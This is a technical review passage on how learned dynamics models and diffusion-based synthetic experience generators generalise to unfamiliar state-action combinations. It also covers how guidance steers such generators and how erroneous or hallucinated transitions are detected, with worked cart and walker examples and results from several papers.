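Avoid-T probably comes close to the favourable case. The agent's next position depends on where it is and how it moves. In Push-T the block can be anywhere, so the agent will have moved left from most positions when the block was on its left. Moving left with the block on the right is a new combination, but the block's position doesn't matter unless the agent touches it. In Stack-T the block's motion depends on where the agent touches it and how the agent is moving, so new combinations of the two matter.

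The ratios can mislead because they depend on the error on the training task. On Cube, Toy-DriftWorld's original error was 0.052, about 930 times that of the AdaLN model. Multiplying the original errors by the ratios gives errors on Cube-Diagonal of 0.053 for AdaLN, 0.046 for the concatenated transformer and 0.030 for Toy-DriftWorld, so the transformers' high accuracy on the training task gave them no advantage on the variant. On Stack-T the errors were between 0.002 and 0.005, which is small if the state coordinates are scaled to a standard deviation of about 1, even though one of these errors is 476 times the original.

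Planning success is also an imperfect measure. The planner tries 300 action sequences at a time and repeatedly refines the best 30. Without contact, many sequences reach the goal, so the planner can succeed with a fairly inaccurate model. Cube-Hop also leaves the cube where it is, which makes success easier than on the original task.

Five other models worked from images. LeWorldModel, Sensorimotor World Model and DINO-WM are JEPAs, and DINO-WM uses a fixed, pretrained image encoder. DriftWorld and IRASim generate images. The five models' error ratios were mostly below 10, but Nam and colleagues warn against comparing errors across models that predict in different spaces. Planning with LeWorldModel succeeded in 85% of Push-T episodes but 27% of Avoid-T episodes. The AdaLN model, which has the same type of predictor but receives the true state, reached 100% on Avoid-T. Much of the failure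 therefore came from reading images that contained unfamiliar combinations of objects.

Sensorimotor World Model also learns to infer the action from two successive states, which should make it less likely to ignore actions. Its success rate stayed at 85% on Avoid-T but fell to 32% on Stack-T, and its error on Cube-Hop grew 84-fold.

### Choosing the inputs in advance

One remedy is to restrict which inputs can affect each prediction. *MoCoDA* (Pitis, Creager and colleagues, 2022) does this by giving the model a mask that marks which connections exist in the current state. It then samples new combinations whose parts follow the recorded distributions and uses the model to predict the next states.

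They derived how much data such a model needs when the numbers of states |S| and actions |A| are finite. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, an ordinary model needs |S|²|A|/ε² transitions for an error of ε. If there are m regimes and the dynamics in each divide into k independent rules, the requirement becomes

m k² (|S|²|A|/m²)^(1/k) / ε²

Suppose each of the two carts has 100 possible positions and 10 possible shifts. Then |S| = 10,000 and |A| = 100, so |S|²|A| is 10 billion. With one regime and two rules, the corresponding factor is 400,000, 25,000 times smaller. Adding objects reduces this advantage, because the number of regimes can grow exponentially.

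The simplest experiment used a point moving in a square. Its horizontal and vertical movements were independent except in the top right quarter, where each component of the action affected both coordinates. The recorded paths left the centre of the square empty. The table gives mean squared errors multiplied by 100.

| Model | Recorded distribution | New combinations | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
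| All inputs allowed | 0.14 | 0.95 | 4.40 |
| Independent everywhere | 0.36 | 0.41 | 3.17 |
| Correct mask | 0.23 | 0.33 | 2.03 |

The unrestricted model was the most accurate on the recorded distribution and the least accurate elsewhere. Random pairs were hard for every model because a position and a movement chosen at random may never have occurred together, even along one axis, and Proposition 1 would not cover these pairs.

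Pitis and colleagues also trained policies for a simulated robot that sweeps boxes across a table with a hook. In the training data, the robot always moved one of two boxes and left the other near the centre, but the test required moving both to the same side. A policy trained on the recorded data alone succeeded 0.7% of the time. Adding generated transitions raised this to 39%, and spreading the generated box positions evenly over the table raised it to 84%. The same two steps gave success rates of 29% and 26% with an unrestricted dynamics model. These results are evidence that correct structure in the dynamics model helps, but the researchers supplied that structure themselves.

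### Separating the effect of the action

A weaker assumption is that the next state is the sum of a part that depends on the state and a part that depends on the action, s' = f(s) + g(a). Three transitions can then determine a fourth. Suppose that with no action, wind pushes a cart from 2 to 2.1 and from 8 to 8.3, and that an action of 1 takes it from 2 to 3.1. The action added 1, so the same action at 8 should take the cart to 9.3, even if no controller ever tried it there. If a wall stopped the cart at 9, the prediction would be off by 0.3.

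*DWM* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser version of this idea for models that predict from images. It calls the change that would happen without any action the world effect, and treats the rest as the effect of the action. The action's effect can still depend on the state, so the method doesn't guarantee that it carries over from one state to another.

During training, an extra output predicts the world effect. Training pushes this output to stay the same when the current action is swapped for one from another example, but to differ between states. A second term penalizes overlap between the world effect and the remainder. Planning uses only the original output.

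LeWorldModel's planning success fell from 94% on Push-T to 32% on a version in which gravity keeps the block sliding. Success was 30% when 30% of the training frames had no action, so a lack of such examples was apparently not the main problem. Adding the extra training objectives raised success to 44% and cut one-step prediction error from 0.372 to 0.038.

The comparison also included gravity directions and strengths that were absent from training. Averaged over two of these settings, success was 44% with DWM and 30% without it. But changing gravity changes the dynamics, so these results don't test new combinations under fixed dynamics. The model for the sliding block also trained on data from a random policy, which avoids most of the links between states and actions that cause problems in AnyGoal. Zhang and colleagues therefore show that the separation improves prediction and planning,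 but not that it fixes models trained on expert data.

### Symmetry

A symmetry in the dynamics gives exact new transitions without a learned model. If the dynamics are the same everywhere along a track, then f(s + c, a) = f(s, a) + c for every shift c, so adding c to both s and s' turns one correct transition into another. For example, shifting the recorded transition (2.0, 0.6, 2.6) by 12 metres gives (14.0, 0.6, 14.6), which is exact even though it is far outside the data.

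Shifting only s would violate the dynamics, and so would shifting only one of two carts joined by a spring. The walker's designers already used translation invariance when they left its horizontal position out of the state. The dynamics are not invariant to shifts in the walker's height, because the floor doesn't move with it.

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Learned Dynamics by Learning Pseudometrics and Constraint Manifolds* (Lin, Chou and Berenson, 2024) describes a method for removing unnecessary inputs from a learned dynamics model. The method finds recorded points that are far apart but change at nearly the same rate, and learns a distance that treats them as close. It then removes the coordinates with a weight near zero in this distance, since they have little effect on the dynamics. For a simulated wheeled robot, it removed both position coordinates. When the robot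 then drove in an area outside the training positions, with mostly different headings, the total error over 100 steps fell from 9.1 to 3.9.

The method also learns constraints on motion. For example, a wheeled robot can't move sideways, so if it faces along the x-axis and the model predicts a velocity of (1.0, 0.2), the nearest permitted velocity is (1.0, 0). The table shows the effect of each addition for a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane at positions and speeds beyond the training range. The basic model is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts from similar recorded points.

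| Model | Total error, no noise | Total error, noise level 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 87.9 | 187.6 |
| Position removed | 66.9 | 156.1 |
| Position removed, learned constraints | 64.8 | 85.4 |
| Position removed, ideal constraints | 23.8 | 41.5 |

The learned constraints barely reduced the error on noise-free data, although ideal constraints reduced it by nearly two thirds. The learned constraints helped much more when the data was noisy. Errors varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 72 for the model with learned constraints on noise-free data. Removing position also can't help with unfamiliar speeds, because speed still affects the dynamics.

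Exchanging identical objects is another symmetry. If two identical, unconnected carts swap positions and actions, their next positions swap too. *Learning Causal Dynamics Models in Object-Oriented Environments* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2024) builds this symmetry into a model by using the same predictor for every object of a class. The model also learns which inputs matter by measuring how much worse its predictions become when one is left out.

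The experiment used a small grid world where a mouse looks for food and avoids monsters and traps. The training data contained deliberately misleading correlations, and changing the starting states produced unfamiliar situations. The table gives average log-likelihoods (higher is better).

| Model | Training data | New data, same distribution | Unfamiliar starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared predictors, learned inputs | 32.2 | 26.8 | 11.2 |
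| Shared predictors, all inputs | 30.0 | −65.0 | −1.5 billion |
| Ordinary perceptron | 5.7 | −16 million | −80 billion |

The very large negative values partly reflect overconfidence. If a model predicts a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.01 and is wrong by 1, that single prediction has a log-likelihood of about −5,000. In planning from unfamiliar starts, the average return was 75 with the model that had learned inputs and 62 with the one that used all inputs. This advantage is uncertain because the spread over five training runs was 17.5 for the model with learned inputs.

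### When the assumed structure is false

A false assumption can turn a correct recorded transition into a wrong generated one. If there is a wall at 10, shifting both positions in (2.0, 0.6, 2.6) by 7.8 gives (9.8, 0.6, 10.4), but the cart would stop at 10.

The error may be hard to notice in the recorded data. In the spring example, a model that assumes the carts are independent and predicts x' = x + a is wrong by at most 0.1 metres while the carts stay within a metre of each other, but by 0.6 metres at x = 2 and y = 8.

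Assuming that parts of a system are independent can improve predictions for new combinations even when the assumption is partly false. In the square studied by Pitis and colleagues, horizontal and vertical movements were independent except in one quarter. A model that assumed they were independent everywhere had more than twice the error of an unrestricted model on the recorded distribution, but less than half the unrestricted model's error on new combinations.

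Real machines can also violate constraints that hold in theory. On a physical wheeled robot, Lin and colleagues compared the ideal rule, which forbids sideways motion, with a rule learned from data. At the highest noise level, the total error was 1.33 with the learned rule and 1.38 with the ideal one. That difference is much smaller than the variation between runs, so the learned rule could replace the ideal one without an obvious loss.

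When objects of the same class behave differently, Yu and colleagues suggest splitting the class or adding attributes that explain the difference. In the computer game StarCraft, for example, a single class for marines and the alien zerglings would need an attribute such as attack range. If the designer doesn't know what distinguishes the objects, the model can learn a separate hidden code for each one, but this loses part of the advantage of sharing.

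Learning the structure from data doesn't remove the risk. Suppose two carts share a track but never meet in the recordings. A method that selects useful inputs will treat the carts as independent, and the resulting model will accurately predict withheld transitions from the same controller. But it will predict that the carts pass through each other when they should collide.

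## Steering generation away from the data

SynthER produces distant transitions only by chance, but there are good reasons to produce them on purpose. The policy in training usually acts differently from the policies that collected the data, and it needs to learn the results of its own actions. It may also learn more from rare transitions than from common ones. A walker's recordings might contain thousands of ordinary steps and a handful of recoveries from a stumble, and a policy that already walks has little left to learn from the ordinary steps.

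Guidance steers a diffusion model towards such transitions while it generates them. The user supplies a function h(x) that is high for desirable transitions, and the sampler follows the gradient of h along with the score.

### What an exact push does

If the generator has density p(x), the usual goal is to sample from the tilted density q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(λh(x)), where λ is the weight of the guidance. Taking logarithms and then gradients gives

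∇ log q(x) = ∇ log p(x) + λ∇h(x)

If h is the log-probability of the action under some policy π, the tilt multiplies the density by π(a|s)^λ.

An exact tilt changes only how often each transition occurs, so q is zero wherever p is zero. The cart's controller never pushed left from below 5, so no weight could make a perfect model of its data generate such a push. A trained network, however, assigns a little probability everywhere, and strong guidance can move samples into regions that have only this small probability.

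Suppose the generator's samples scatter around the transition relation with variance σ². Let u be a sample's distance off the relation and g⊥ the component of ∇h at right angles to it. Near the relation,

log q = −u²/(2σ²) + λg⊥u + constant = −(u − λσ²g⊥)²/(2σ²) + constant

The tilt therefore moves the samples off the relation by λσ²g⊥ and leaves their scatter unchanged. The same formula gives the shift along the relation, but with the data's much larger variance in that direction.

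For the cart with s' = s + a, take h = 10a, which favours pushes to the right. Following its gradient changes a but not s', which moves samples partly off the plane of correct transitions. The gradient has a component of 5.8 perpendicular to the plane and 8.2 along it. If samples have a standard deviation of 0.01 perpendicular to the plane and 0.3 along it, steering with a weight of 1 moves them 0.73 along the plane and only 0.0006 off it.

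When the generator is less precise, weaker guidance is enough to push samples off the relation. The average squared distance off the relation is σ²(1 + (λσg⊥)²), so guidance doubles it at a weight of λ = 1/(σg⊥). For the cart, this weight is 17 when the scatter σ is 0.01 and 1.7 when it is 0.1.

### Why practical guidance can miss

The sampler needs a guided score at every noise level, but the formula for ∇ log q holds only for clean data. Jackson, Matthews and colleagues (2024) explain in *Policy-Guided Diffusion* why a formula for noisy data is hard to get when the guide is a policy. In a clean trajectory, the action depends only on the current state. When independent noise is added to every number, neighbouring states and actions carry extra information about the action, and the formula no longer splits into a data part and a policy part. They therefore use the clean formula at noisy steps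 too, relying on it to become accurate as the noise disappears.

Goli, Gimelfarb and colleagues (2025), in *STITCH-OPE*, derive how this changes a single sampling step. Without guidance, the step is drawn from a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. A guide with gradient g shifts the mean to μ + Σg. This shift has the same form as λσ²g⊥, but Σ describes the sampling noise rather than the thickness of the relation. That noise is usually equal in all directions, so the guide pushes the sample off the relation as readily as along it.

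Later denoising steps can return a sample to the relation after guidance pushes it off. If the relation is flat, the denoiser is perfect and the guide gradient is constant, solving the sampling equation without fresh noise leaves the sample displaced from the relation by λσ(σ_max − σ)g⊥ at sampler noise level σ. This displacement is zero at the end of sampling, but before then the sample is λ(σ_max − σ)g⊥ noise standard deviations from the relation. With SynthER's σ_max of 80 and λg⊥ = 0.1, that is about 8 standard deviations at σ = 1. Almost none of the denoiser's training inputs are that far away, so a real network may not bring the sample back to the right place.

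Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models* that guidance can push samples off the data's subspace when that subspace is flat and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Under one noise schedule, the average sample late in the process is off the subspace by more than 0.08 times the guidance weight times the length of the gradient.

To fix this, they evaluate the objective on the denoiser's guess of the clean sample and differentiate through the denoiser. For data on a flat subspace, the guess depends only on the part of the input within the subspace, so the gradient also lies within it. If the cart data spread equally in all directions on their plane, the gradient for increasing a has components of −1/3 on s, 2/3 on a and 1/3 on s', which preserves s' = s + a. The guarantee holds for any distribution on a flat subspace but doesn't extend to curved relations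 or contacts.

With synthetic data, one can compute the tilted distribution and measure how far guided samples are from it. *On the Guidance of Flow Matching* (2025) did this for flow matching, a relative of diffusion, and found that the gap shrank as the sampler used more random draws to estimate the guide. In the two-dimensional tests of *Behavior-Regularized Diffusion Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a learned guide that was weak in the early steps and strong in the last ones produced samples that closely matched the target. None of these tests involves dynamics, so they don't show whether guided samples stay on a thin relation.

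### Guiding with the policy in training

Jackson and colleagues train a diffusion model on 16-step trajectories and guide it with the policy they want to improve. The distribution they aim for is

F(τ) ∝ p_off(τ) × π(a₀|s₀)^λ × π(a₁|s₁)^λ × …

where τ is a trajectory and p_off the distribution of the recorded data. To get the trajectories that π would really produce, one would also have to divide by the behaviour policy's probabilities. Jackson and colleagues leave this out because the behaviour policy is usually unknown, and they argue that the omission helps by keeping samples near the data.

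The sampler guides only the actions. It computes the policy's gradient at the denoised trajectory, scales it to length 1 and adds it to the noisy actions, with a weight that decreases with the noise. Using the denoised trajectory and scaling the gradient both lowered dynamics error. But the gradient does not pass through the denoiser, so Guo and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply, and the states adjust to the changed actions only through later denoising.

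They tested models trained on the medium dataset of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with target policies trained on random, medium and expert data. They compared these models with PETS, an ensemble of forward models that predicts one step at a time. As λ rose from about 0.1 to 10, the probability of the generated actions under the target policy rose steadily for all three policies. At λ = 1, this probability matched that of PETS, and the dynamics error over the 16 steps was significantly lower than that of PETS for every policy. The error was also similar across the three policies, while PETS had much higher errors with the random and expert ones. The paper plots these errors but doesn't list their values.

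Equally probable actions can still be at different distances from the data. Suppose the behaviour policy's actions have mean 0, the target policy's have mean 2, and both have standard deviation 1. We can then calculate the product distribution exactly. The last column gives the average log-probability under the target policy, relative to its most likely action.

| Source of actions | Mean | Standard deviation | Log-probability |
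|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0 | 1 | −2.5 |
| λ = 1 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.75 |
| λ = 1.56 | 1.22 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| λ = 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Target policy | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |

At λ = 1.56, the guided actions are as probable under the target policy as the policy's own actions. Their mean has moved only 61% of the way from the data's mean to the policy's, but they are also less varied, which raises their probability. PETS draws its actions from the target policy, so some of its larger error may come from going further from the data. Its errors also accumulate from step to step.

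Policies trained on the guided data did better with TD3+BC, one of the two learning algorithms. Their average score on nine locomotion datasets was 49.5, compared with 44.5 for policies trained on real data and 41.1 for those trained on unguided samples. With IQL, the three averages were within about one point of each other.

Jackson and colleagues measured action probability at different values of λ, but they compared dynamics error only without guidance and at λ = 1. They expect strong guidance to reduce accuracy, since they recommend tuning λ to avoid high dynamics error when the two policies are far apart.

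### Removing the pull of the old policy

Goli and colleagues restore the missing division by the behaviour policy's probability. They want to estimate how well a target policy would perform without running it, and samples that lean towards the behaviour policy would bias the estimate. They therefore add the gradient of the target policy's log-probability and subtract that of the behaviour policy. In a toy environment where the two policies turn in opposite directions, guidance without the subtraction produced trajectories that stayed where the behaviour policy went.

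In theory, giving both terms a weight of 1 produces exactly the target policy's trajectories. Goli and colleagues warn against this weighting in practice because it can push sampling too far from the data and produce infeasible trajectories. They usually give the subtracted term the smaller weight.

The two Gaussian policies show why full strength is risky. For an action a, the gradient of the target policy's log-probability is 2 − a, which shrinks to zero as the action approaches 2. The gradient of the difference between the two log-probabilities is 2 everywhere, so only the learned score can stop the action from overshooting. It must do so two standard deviations from the behaviour policy's mean, where there were few training examples. The paper's main results evaluate the estimated returns, which would reveal bad transitions only indirectly.

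### Asking for rare transitions

Wang, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritized Generative Replay*, guide a generator like SynthER while the agent is still collecting data. Each transition gets a relevance score c, and the generator learns to produce transitions with a requested score. They tried several definitions:

- **Return:** the value that the agent's learned value function assigns to the state.
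- **Temporal-difference error:** the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value estimated for the current state and action.
- **Curiosity:** half the squared error of a learned forward model on the transition.
- **Novelty:** a count-based estimate of how rarely the agent has tried the state and action, or the error of a network trained to imitate a fixed random one.

The method uses classifier-free guidance. A single network learns the score both with and without c, and the sampler combines them as

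∇ log p(x) + ω(∇ log p(x|c) − ∇ log p(x))

By Bayes' rule, the difference in brackets is the gradient of log p(c|x), so this is again the data score plus a weighted guide. At ω = 1 the sum is the conditional score, which the network has learned at every noise level, so the noisy-step approximation isn't needed, but it is needed when ω is above 1.

Guiding generation by curiosity could make the generated transitions less accurate. A transition with the wrong next state also has a large forward-model error, so the curiosity gradient pushes samples away from the dynamics that model has learned. Wang and colleagues nevertheless found that the dynamics errors of 10,000 generated transitions were highly similar with and without curiosity guidance in each of three environments. A likely reason is that they request only curiosity scores taken from the most relevant recorded transitions, so the generator's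 training data include real examples of the rare transitions it should produce.

The measurement covers only one guided setting, so it doesn't show what happens as ω grows. It also doesn't include how far the generated samples are from the data. The evidence of novelty consists of a two-dimensional projection, in which guided and unguided samples separate as training goes on, and higher curiosity scores for the real transitions that the guided agent later visited.

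The guided agent's average return on the walker was 5,682 after 100,000 steps, against 4,829 with SynthER. Requesting high rewards worked badly, with a return of 510 on a four-legged walking task, against 727 for SynthER and 928 for curiosity. Wang and colleagues explain that the agent doesn't learn from high-reward transitions how to reach the states where those rewards are available.

Guidance by curiosity can also reward noise as if it were novelty. In a maze where random pixels filled a quarter of the image, it gave an average return of 9.3. The average return was 21.9 when guidance instead used a score based on whether the agent could have reached a view from earlier ones within a few actions.

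### Guiding by return or by source

*GTA* adds a limited amount of noise to a recorded trajectory, then denoises it while conditioning on a higher return, for example 1.3 times the original. Scaling the target from each trajectory's own return avoids the harm the paper found with targets far above that return. On locomotion data, GTA's samples were further from the recorded ones than SynthER's, and their dynamics error was comparably low.

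The paper also found that single transitions had at least five times the dynamics error of trajectories longer than 16 steps. If scatter around the relation causes that difference, the scatter is at least 2.2 times (√5) as large for single transitions, and the exact-tilt formula predicts that guidance would double their error at less than half the weight needed to double that of the longer trajectories.

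Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning with Classifier-Free Diffusion Generation*, use guidance for an agent that first learns from a fixed dataset and then keeps learning in the environment. They label each transition "offline" or "online" and generate both kinds, but more online transitions because they fit the current policy better.

Huang, Liu and colleagues measured success by the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the real online transitions, which is zero for identical distributions. It was 0.69 for the offline data, 0.64 for data from an earlier guided method, EDIS, and 0.61 for data from their own method. If they used natural logarithms, the maximum is 0.693, so the offline data hardly overlapped with the online data, and the generated data remained far from it too. The divergence doesn't test whether each next state follows from its state and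 action. In an ablation on locomotion tasks, guidance raised the average score from 74.1 to 76.8, and adding generated offline data raised it to 82.1. They report no dynamics error, so it is unclear whether the transitions became more or less accurate as the score rose.

### Moving the action and recomputing the outcome

Guiding a joint generator can produce transitions that depart from the dynamics it has learned. A forward model avoids this problem if the guide changes only the action and the model then predicts the next state. The resulting transition always follows the learned dynamics, so it is wrong only where the model's predictions are wrong.

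de Freitas, Ziakas and Russo (2026), in *Generating Critic-Guided Synthetic Experience in Latent World Models*, work this way with LeWorldModel, which predicts encoded images. Their method generates a transition for a simulated robot arm as follows.

1. Start from a recorded state, or from the previous generated one, and let a policy propose 32 actions, each a block of five consecutive movements with 25 numbers in all.

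2. Move each proposal a distance of 0.02 in the direction that most increases the value predicted by a critic, a network that estimates future reward. The critic judges the states that the model predicts over two blocks.

3. Keep the proposal with the highest predicted value and store the model's next state for it.

The gradient step in the second stage changes each number by only about 0.004 on a scale from −1 to 1, so choosing among the proposals may matter as much as the gradient. On a task with a single cube, the success rate was 86.3% when choosing without the gradient step and 90.7% with the full method. Applying the same critic without the world model gave 89.3%, which is within the noise of the full method's result.

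As in the cart example, a generated state can be close to the data and still be wrong. The generated next states were on average 0.62 from the nearest recorded state, but the model's prediction error relative to the true outcomes was 3.40 after one block, almost half the average distance of 7.4 between two states. This error was measured for increasingly long predictions, but not for increasingly large guidance steps.

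### Separating the push from the destination

Measuring dynamics error at a range of guidance weights would show how much guidance a generator tolerates, but an increase in error with guidance weight could have two causes. Guidance may itself distort the relation between state, action and next state, or it may only move samples into regions where the generator was already inaccurate.

Comparing guided and unguided samples at the same distance from the data and in the same phase of the gait would help separate these causes. If the guided samples have larger errors, the push is probably responsible, and a better guide such as Guo and colleagues' could help. If the errors are equal, the generator itself is inaccurate there, and changing how the guide acts at noisy steps would not correct those samples.

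## How distant transitions go wrong, and how errors are detected

Measuring dynamics error requires a simulator that can start from any generated state, and a real robot doesn't provide one. The measure also reduces very different mistakes to a single number. Without a simulator, researchers have to look for other signs that a transition is wrong, each of which reveals only some kinds of error.

Researchers often call such errors hallucinations, but they don't agree on what counts as one. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for every sample that has practically no probability under the data distribution. *MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) uses it only for predictions that the true dynamics rule out. The cart's controller never pushed left from below 5, so a correct move from 4.9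 to 4.8 is a hallucination by the first definition but not by the second. A detector that rejects low-probability samples will therefore also reject correct new combinations.

### Impossible states

The walker with its feet 35 centimetres under the floor is in an impossible state. The torso's height and the joint angles determine where the feet are, so a short geometric calculation can reject any state that puts them below the floor.

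Images can't be checked as directly. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, studied a world model, here a forward model that predicts video. An encoder compresses each frame into a code, a transformer predicts the next code from earlier codes and actions, and a decoder turns codes back into images. When the encoder and decoder reconstructed an image of a maze with an unfamiliar layout, they could put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from the training data. Hansen and Wang call this error perceptual hallucination, and it can happen before the model has predicted anything.

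Their detector decodes a predicted code ẑ into an image, encodes that image, and measures how much the code has changed. A code that doesn't correspond to any familiar image should change a lot. But if the encoder has already replaced the unfamiliar maze with a familiar one, the code may barely change. If a real frame is available, comparing the reconstruction with it would reveal that error.

### Possible states with the wrong successor

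Suppose an action can shift the cart by at most a metre either way. From position 2.0, the cart can reach any position between 1.0 and 3.0, so a predicted next position of 3.4 is wrong whatever the action was. A position of 2.9 is reachable, but predicting it is still wrong if the action moved the cart by 0.6 metres.

MEND, the method of Alrasheed and colleagues, detects unreachable next states in world models that predict encoded images. It adds noise to the next states of real transitions and trains a small network to estimate the score of p(s'|s), the distribution of next states given the current one. It then uses the squared length of this score at a predicted next state to detect whether that state is unreachable. At low noise σ, the score at a point a distance r from the reachable states has length about r/σ². For the cart with σ = 0.1, the length is about 40 at the prediction of 3.4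 and almost zero at 2.9, assuming the data cover all the allowed shifts.

A transition can look typical and still be wrong, as the prediction of 2.9 shows. Part of an error can push the predicted state out of the set of reachable states, and part can shift it within that set. A detector that doesn't use the action can detect only the first part. The walker has six torques, so the next states reachable from one state form a surface of at most six dimensions in a 17-dimensional space. If errors were equally large in every direction, about a third of their squared length would lie within that surface and go undetected.

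Alrasheed and colleagues tested MEND on two simulated navigation tasks. They labelled a prediction wrong if its error was above the median, so many of the "hallucinations" were just worse than average. They report AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random wrong prediction above a random correct one (0.5 is guessing). MEND reached 0.80 on one task and 0.69 on the other, while a single Gaussian fitted to real states reached 0.65 and 0.63.

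The score also points towards the nearest reachable states, so MEND can use it to correct a prediction. One correction improved at least 98.5% of predictions but reduced the average error by only 6.4% and 3.0%. Alrasheed and colleagues attribute the small gains to errors within the reachable set, which this kind of correction cannot remove.

Using the action didn't improve detection in their experiments, although it should help because it narrows the reachable states to a single point in deterministic dynamics. A score network that also received the action had an AUROC of 0.799. An inverse model, which infers the action from two successive states and compares it with the real one, had an AUROC of 0.49. Their explanation is that the world model had received the action as an input, so even its wrong predictions remained consistent with it. An inverse model might be more useful with a joint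 generator, which produces a and s' together from noise.

### Outcomes that ignore the action

A cart model that learned s' = 0.5s ignores the action, but checks for unfamiliar states won't detect this error because the states it predicts are all familiar. Detecting it requires changing the action and seeing whether the prediction changes, as Nam and colleagues did for models trained on expert data.

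Hansen and Wang test whether a model ignores actions by shuffling the actions within a batch of recorded sequences and dividing the model's error with the shuffled actions by its error with the correct ones. They count actions as ignored if this ratio is below 1.1. For a joint generator, one could hold the state fixed and compare the next states it produces for different actions.

The ratio can rise without the model learning anything about actions. Hansen and Wang finetuned their model on recordings in which every action was zero, and the ratio on ten new tasks rose from 1.29 to 1.55, probably because the model's other errors fell. If shuffling adds 0.02 to an error of 0.10, the ratio is 1.2, but if the original error falls to 0.04, the same addition gives 1.5.

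### Blends of two outcomes

When a cart approaches a wall at speed 2, its next velocity is −2 if it bounces within the time step and 2 if it doesn't. Blending one transition of each kind gives a velocity near 0, which the dynamics never produce.

Aithal and colleagues call such blends mode interpolation. They trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers from three narrow peaks at 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Among 100 million generated numbers, some fell between the peaks, where the true distribution has almost no probability. When they moved the third peak from 3 to 4, far fewer samples fell between it and the peak at 2. In a two-dimensional grid of peaks, blends appeared only between nearest neighbours. If the same holds for transitions, slow impacts should produce more blends than fast ones, because their two outcomes are closer together. At a speed of 0.2, a blend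 would also be only about 0.2 from the recorded transitions.

Score smoothing causes these blends. Chen showed that it spreads samples along the line between records, which is harmless only if every point on that line obeys the dynamics. When Aithal and colleagues sampled with the exact score, the blends disappeared.

Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, found that a stronger penalty on the network's weights, or a smaller training set, made the score smoother and produced more blends. They also derived a lower bound on the model's density at a distance δ from the region where the data are dense:

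p(x) ≥ C exp(−Sδ − Lδ²/2)

C is the lowest model density on the edge of that region, S is the largest length of the score, and L is the score's Lipschitz constant, which is small for a smooth score. With S = 1 and δ = 1, the exponential is 0.22 for L = 1 and 0.0025 for L = 10. The model must therefore generate some samples in the gap if its score is smooth, but may generate very few there if its score is steep.

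Blends can be detected while the model is still generating them. The denoiser's estimate of the clean sample usually settles early, but it keeps changing when the noisy sample lies between two outcomes. With training records at −1 and 1, the exact denoiser's estimate is tanh(x/σ²), where x is the noisy sample and σ is the noise level. As σ falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the estimate stays very close to 1 for a sample at 0.9 but rises from 0.20 to 0.85 for a sample at 0.05.

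Aithal and colleagues measure the variance of this guess over a stretch of denoising steps and discard samples above a threshold:

| Data | Hallucinations removed | Valid samples kept |
|---|---|---|
| Three peaks | 95% | 98% |
| Grid of 25 peaks | 96% | 95% |
| Images of simple shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Photographs of hands | 80% | 81% |

In the images of shapes, a hallucination was a picture with two copies of a shape that never appeared more than once in a training image. About 5% of the generated images were hallucinations, so the filter discarded about as many good images as bad ones. With transitions, the good samples the filter discards might often be real footfalls, where the correct next state also depends sharply on the current one.

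### Wrong rewards and endings

If the walker's torso moves forward at 2 metres per second in both s and s', the reward should be about 3, so a generated reward of 4.5 must be wrong. This check needs no simulator. If the reward function is unknown, a separate network trained to predict r from s, a and s' gives a rougher check.

End-of-episode flags are harder to generate because they are either 0 or 1 and often very rare. Lu and colleagues report that about 0.0001% of transitions in the walker's expert dataset, or one in a million, end an episode. They usually generate 5 million transitions, which should include about five endings. If the continuous output crossed the rounding threshold of 0.5 for one in 10,000 ordinary transitions, there would be about 500 false endings. A learning algorithm would treat each as a point after which no more reward follows.

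For the walker, one can compute the termination flag from the height and tilt in s' instead of using the generated flag. This doesn't work for the rows Campa and colleagues warn about, where s' is the upright state after a reset, because the computed flag would wrongly mark the episode as continuing.

### Errors that build up

When a forward model's output becomes its next input, each error affects later predictions. On one of Alrasheed and colleagues' navigation tasks, the average error grew from 1.77 after one step to 2.37 after five and 2.83 after nine. Applying MEND's correction at every step lowered these errors to 1.63, 2.24 and 2.73. Correcting only at the first step had no lasting effect.

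Errors can also become more concentrated within the image as predictions get longer. The 20% of image patches that looked most suspicious contained about a third of the total error after one step, but over 80% of it late in long predictions. An average over the whole image can therefore hide a large error in a small object, such as the agent.

Hansen and Wang use the term scene divergence for long predictions that become physically implausible. In Pong, for example, the ball may jump back into play after a player scores. They classify a predicted video as divergent if it is no more accurate than repeating the last real frame.

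SynthER generates each transition separately, so errors don't accumulate along a rollout, but they can build up if it trains on its own output. Aithal and colleagues trained a series of diffusion models, each new one on images from the previous model, without adding real data. The share of images with repeated shapes grew exponentially from 5%. When the data came from a grid of 25 peaks, the samples had almost merged into a single cluster by the twentieth generation. Removing high-variance samples before each round of training slowed the decline more than removing samples at random.

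### Warning signs inside a video model

Hansen and Wang tested their detectors on a much larger scale. Their dataset, MMBench2, has 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including walking, moving objects with a robot arm and Atari games. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks and kept ten for later tests. The model generates each new code by flow matching, starting from random noise and refining it over a few steps. They calculated three signals that require no labels and no further training:

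| Signal | Calculation | Intended to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual | u_r = ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖ | perceptual hallucination |
| Flow instability | u_f = average change in the clean guess x̂₁ between successive steps, over the second half of the steps | ignored actions |
| Variance across seeds | u_s = variance of ẑ over N runs with different noise but the same past and action | scene divergence |

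Flow instability resembles Aithal and colleagues' measure, since both track how much the clean guess still moves late in sampling.

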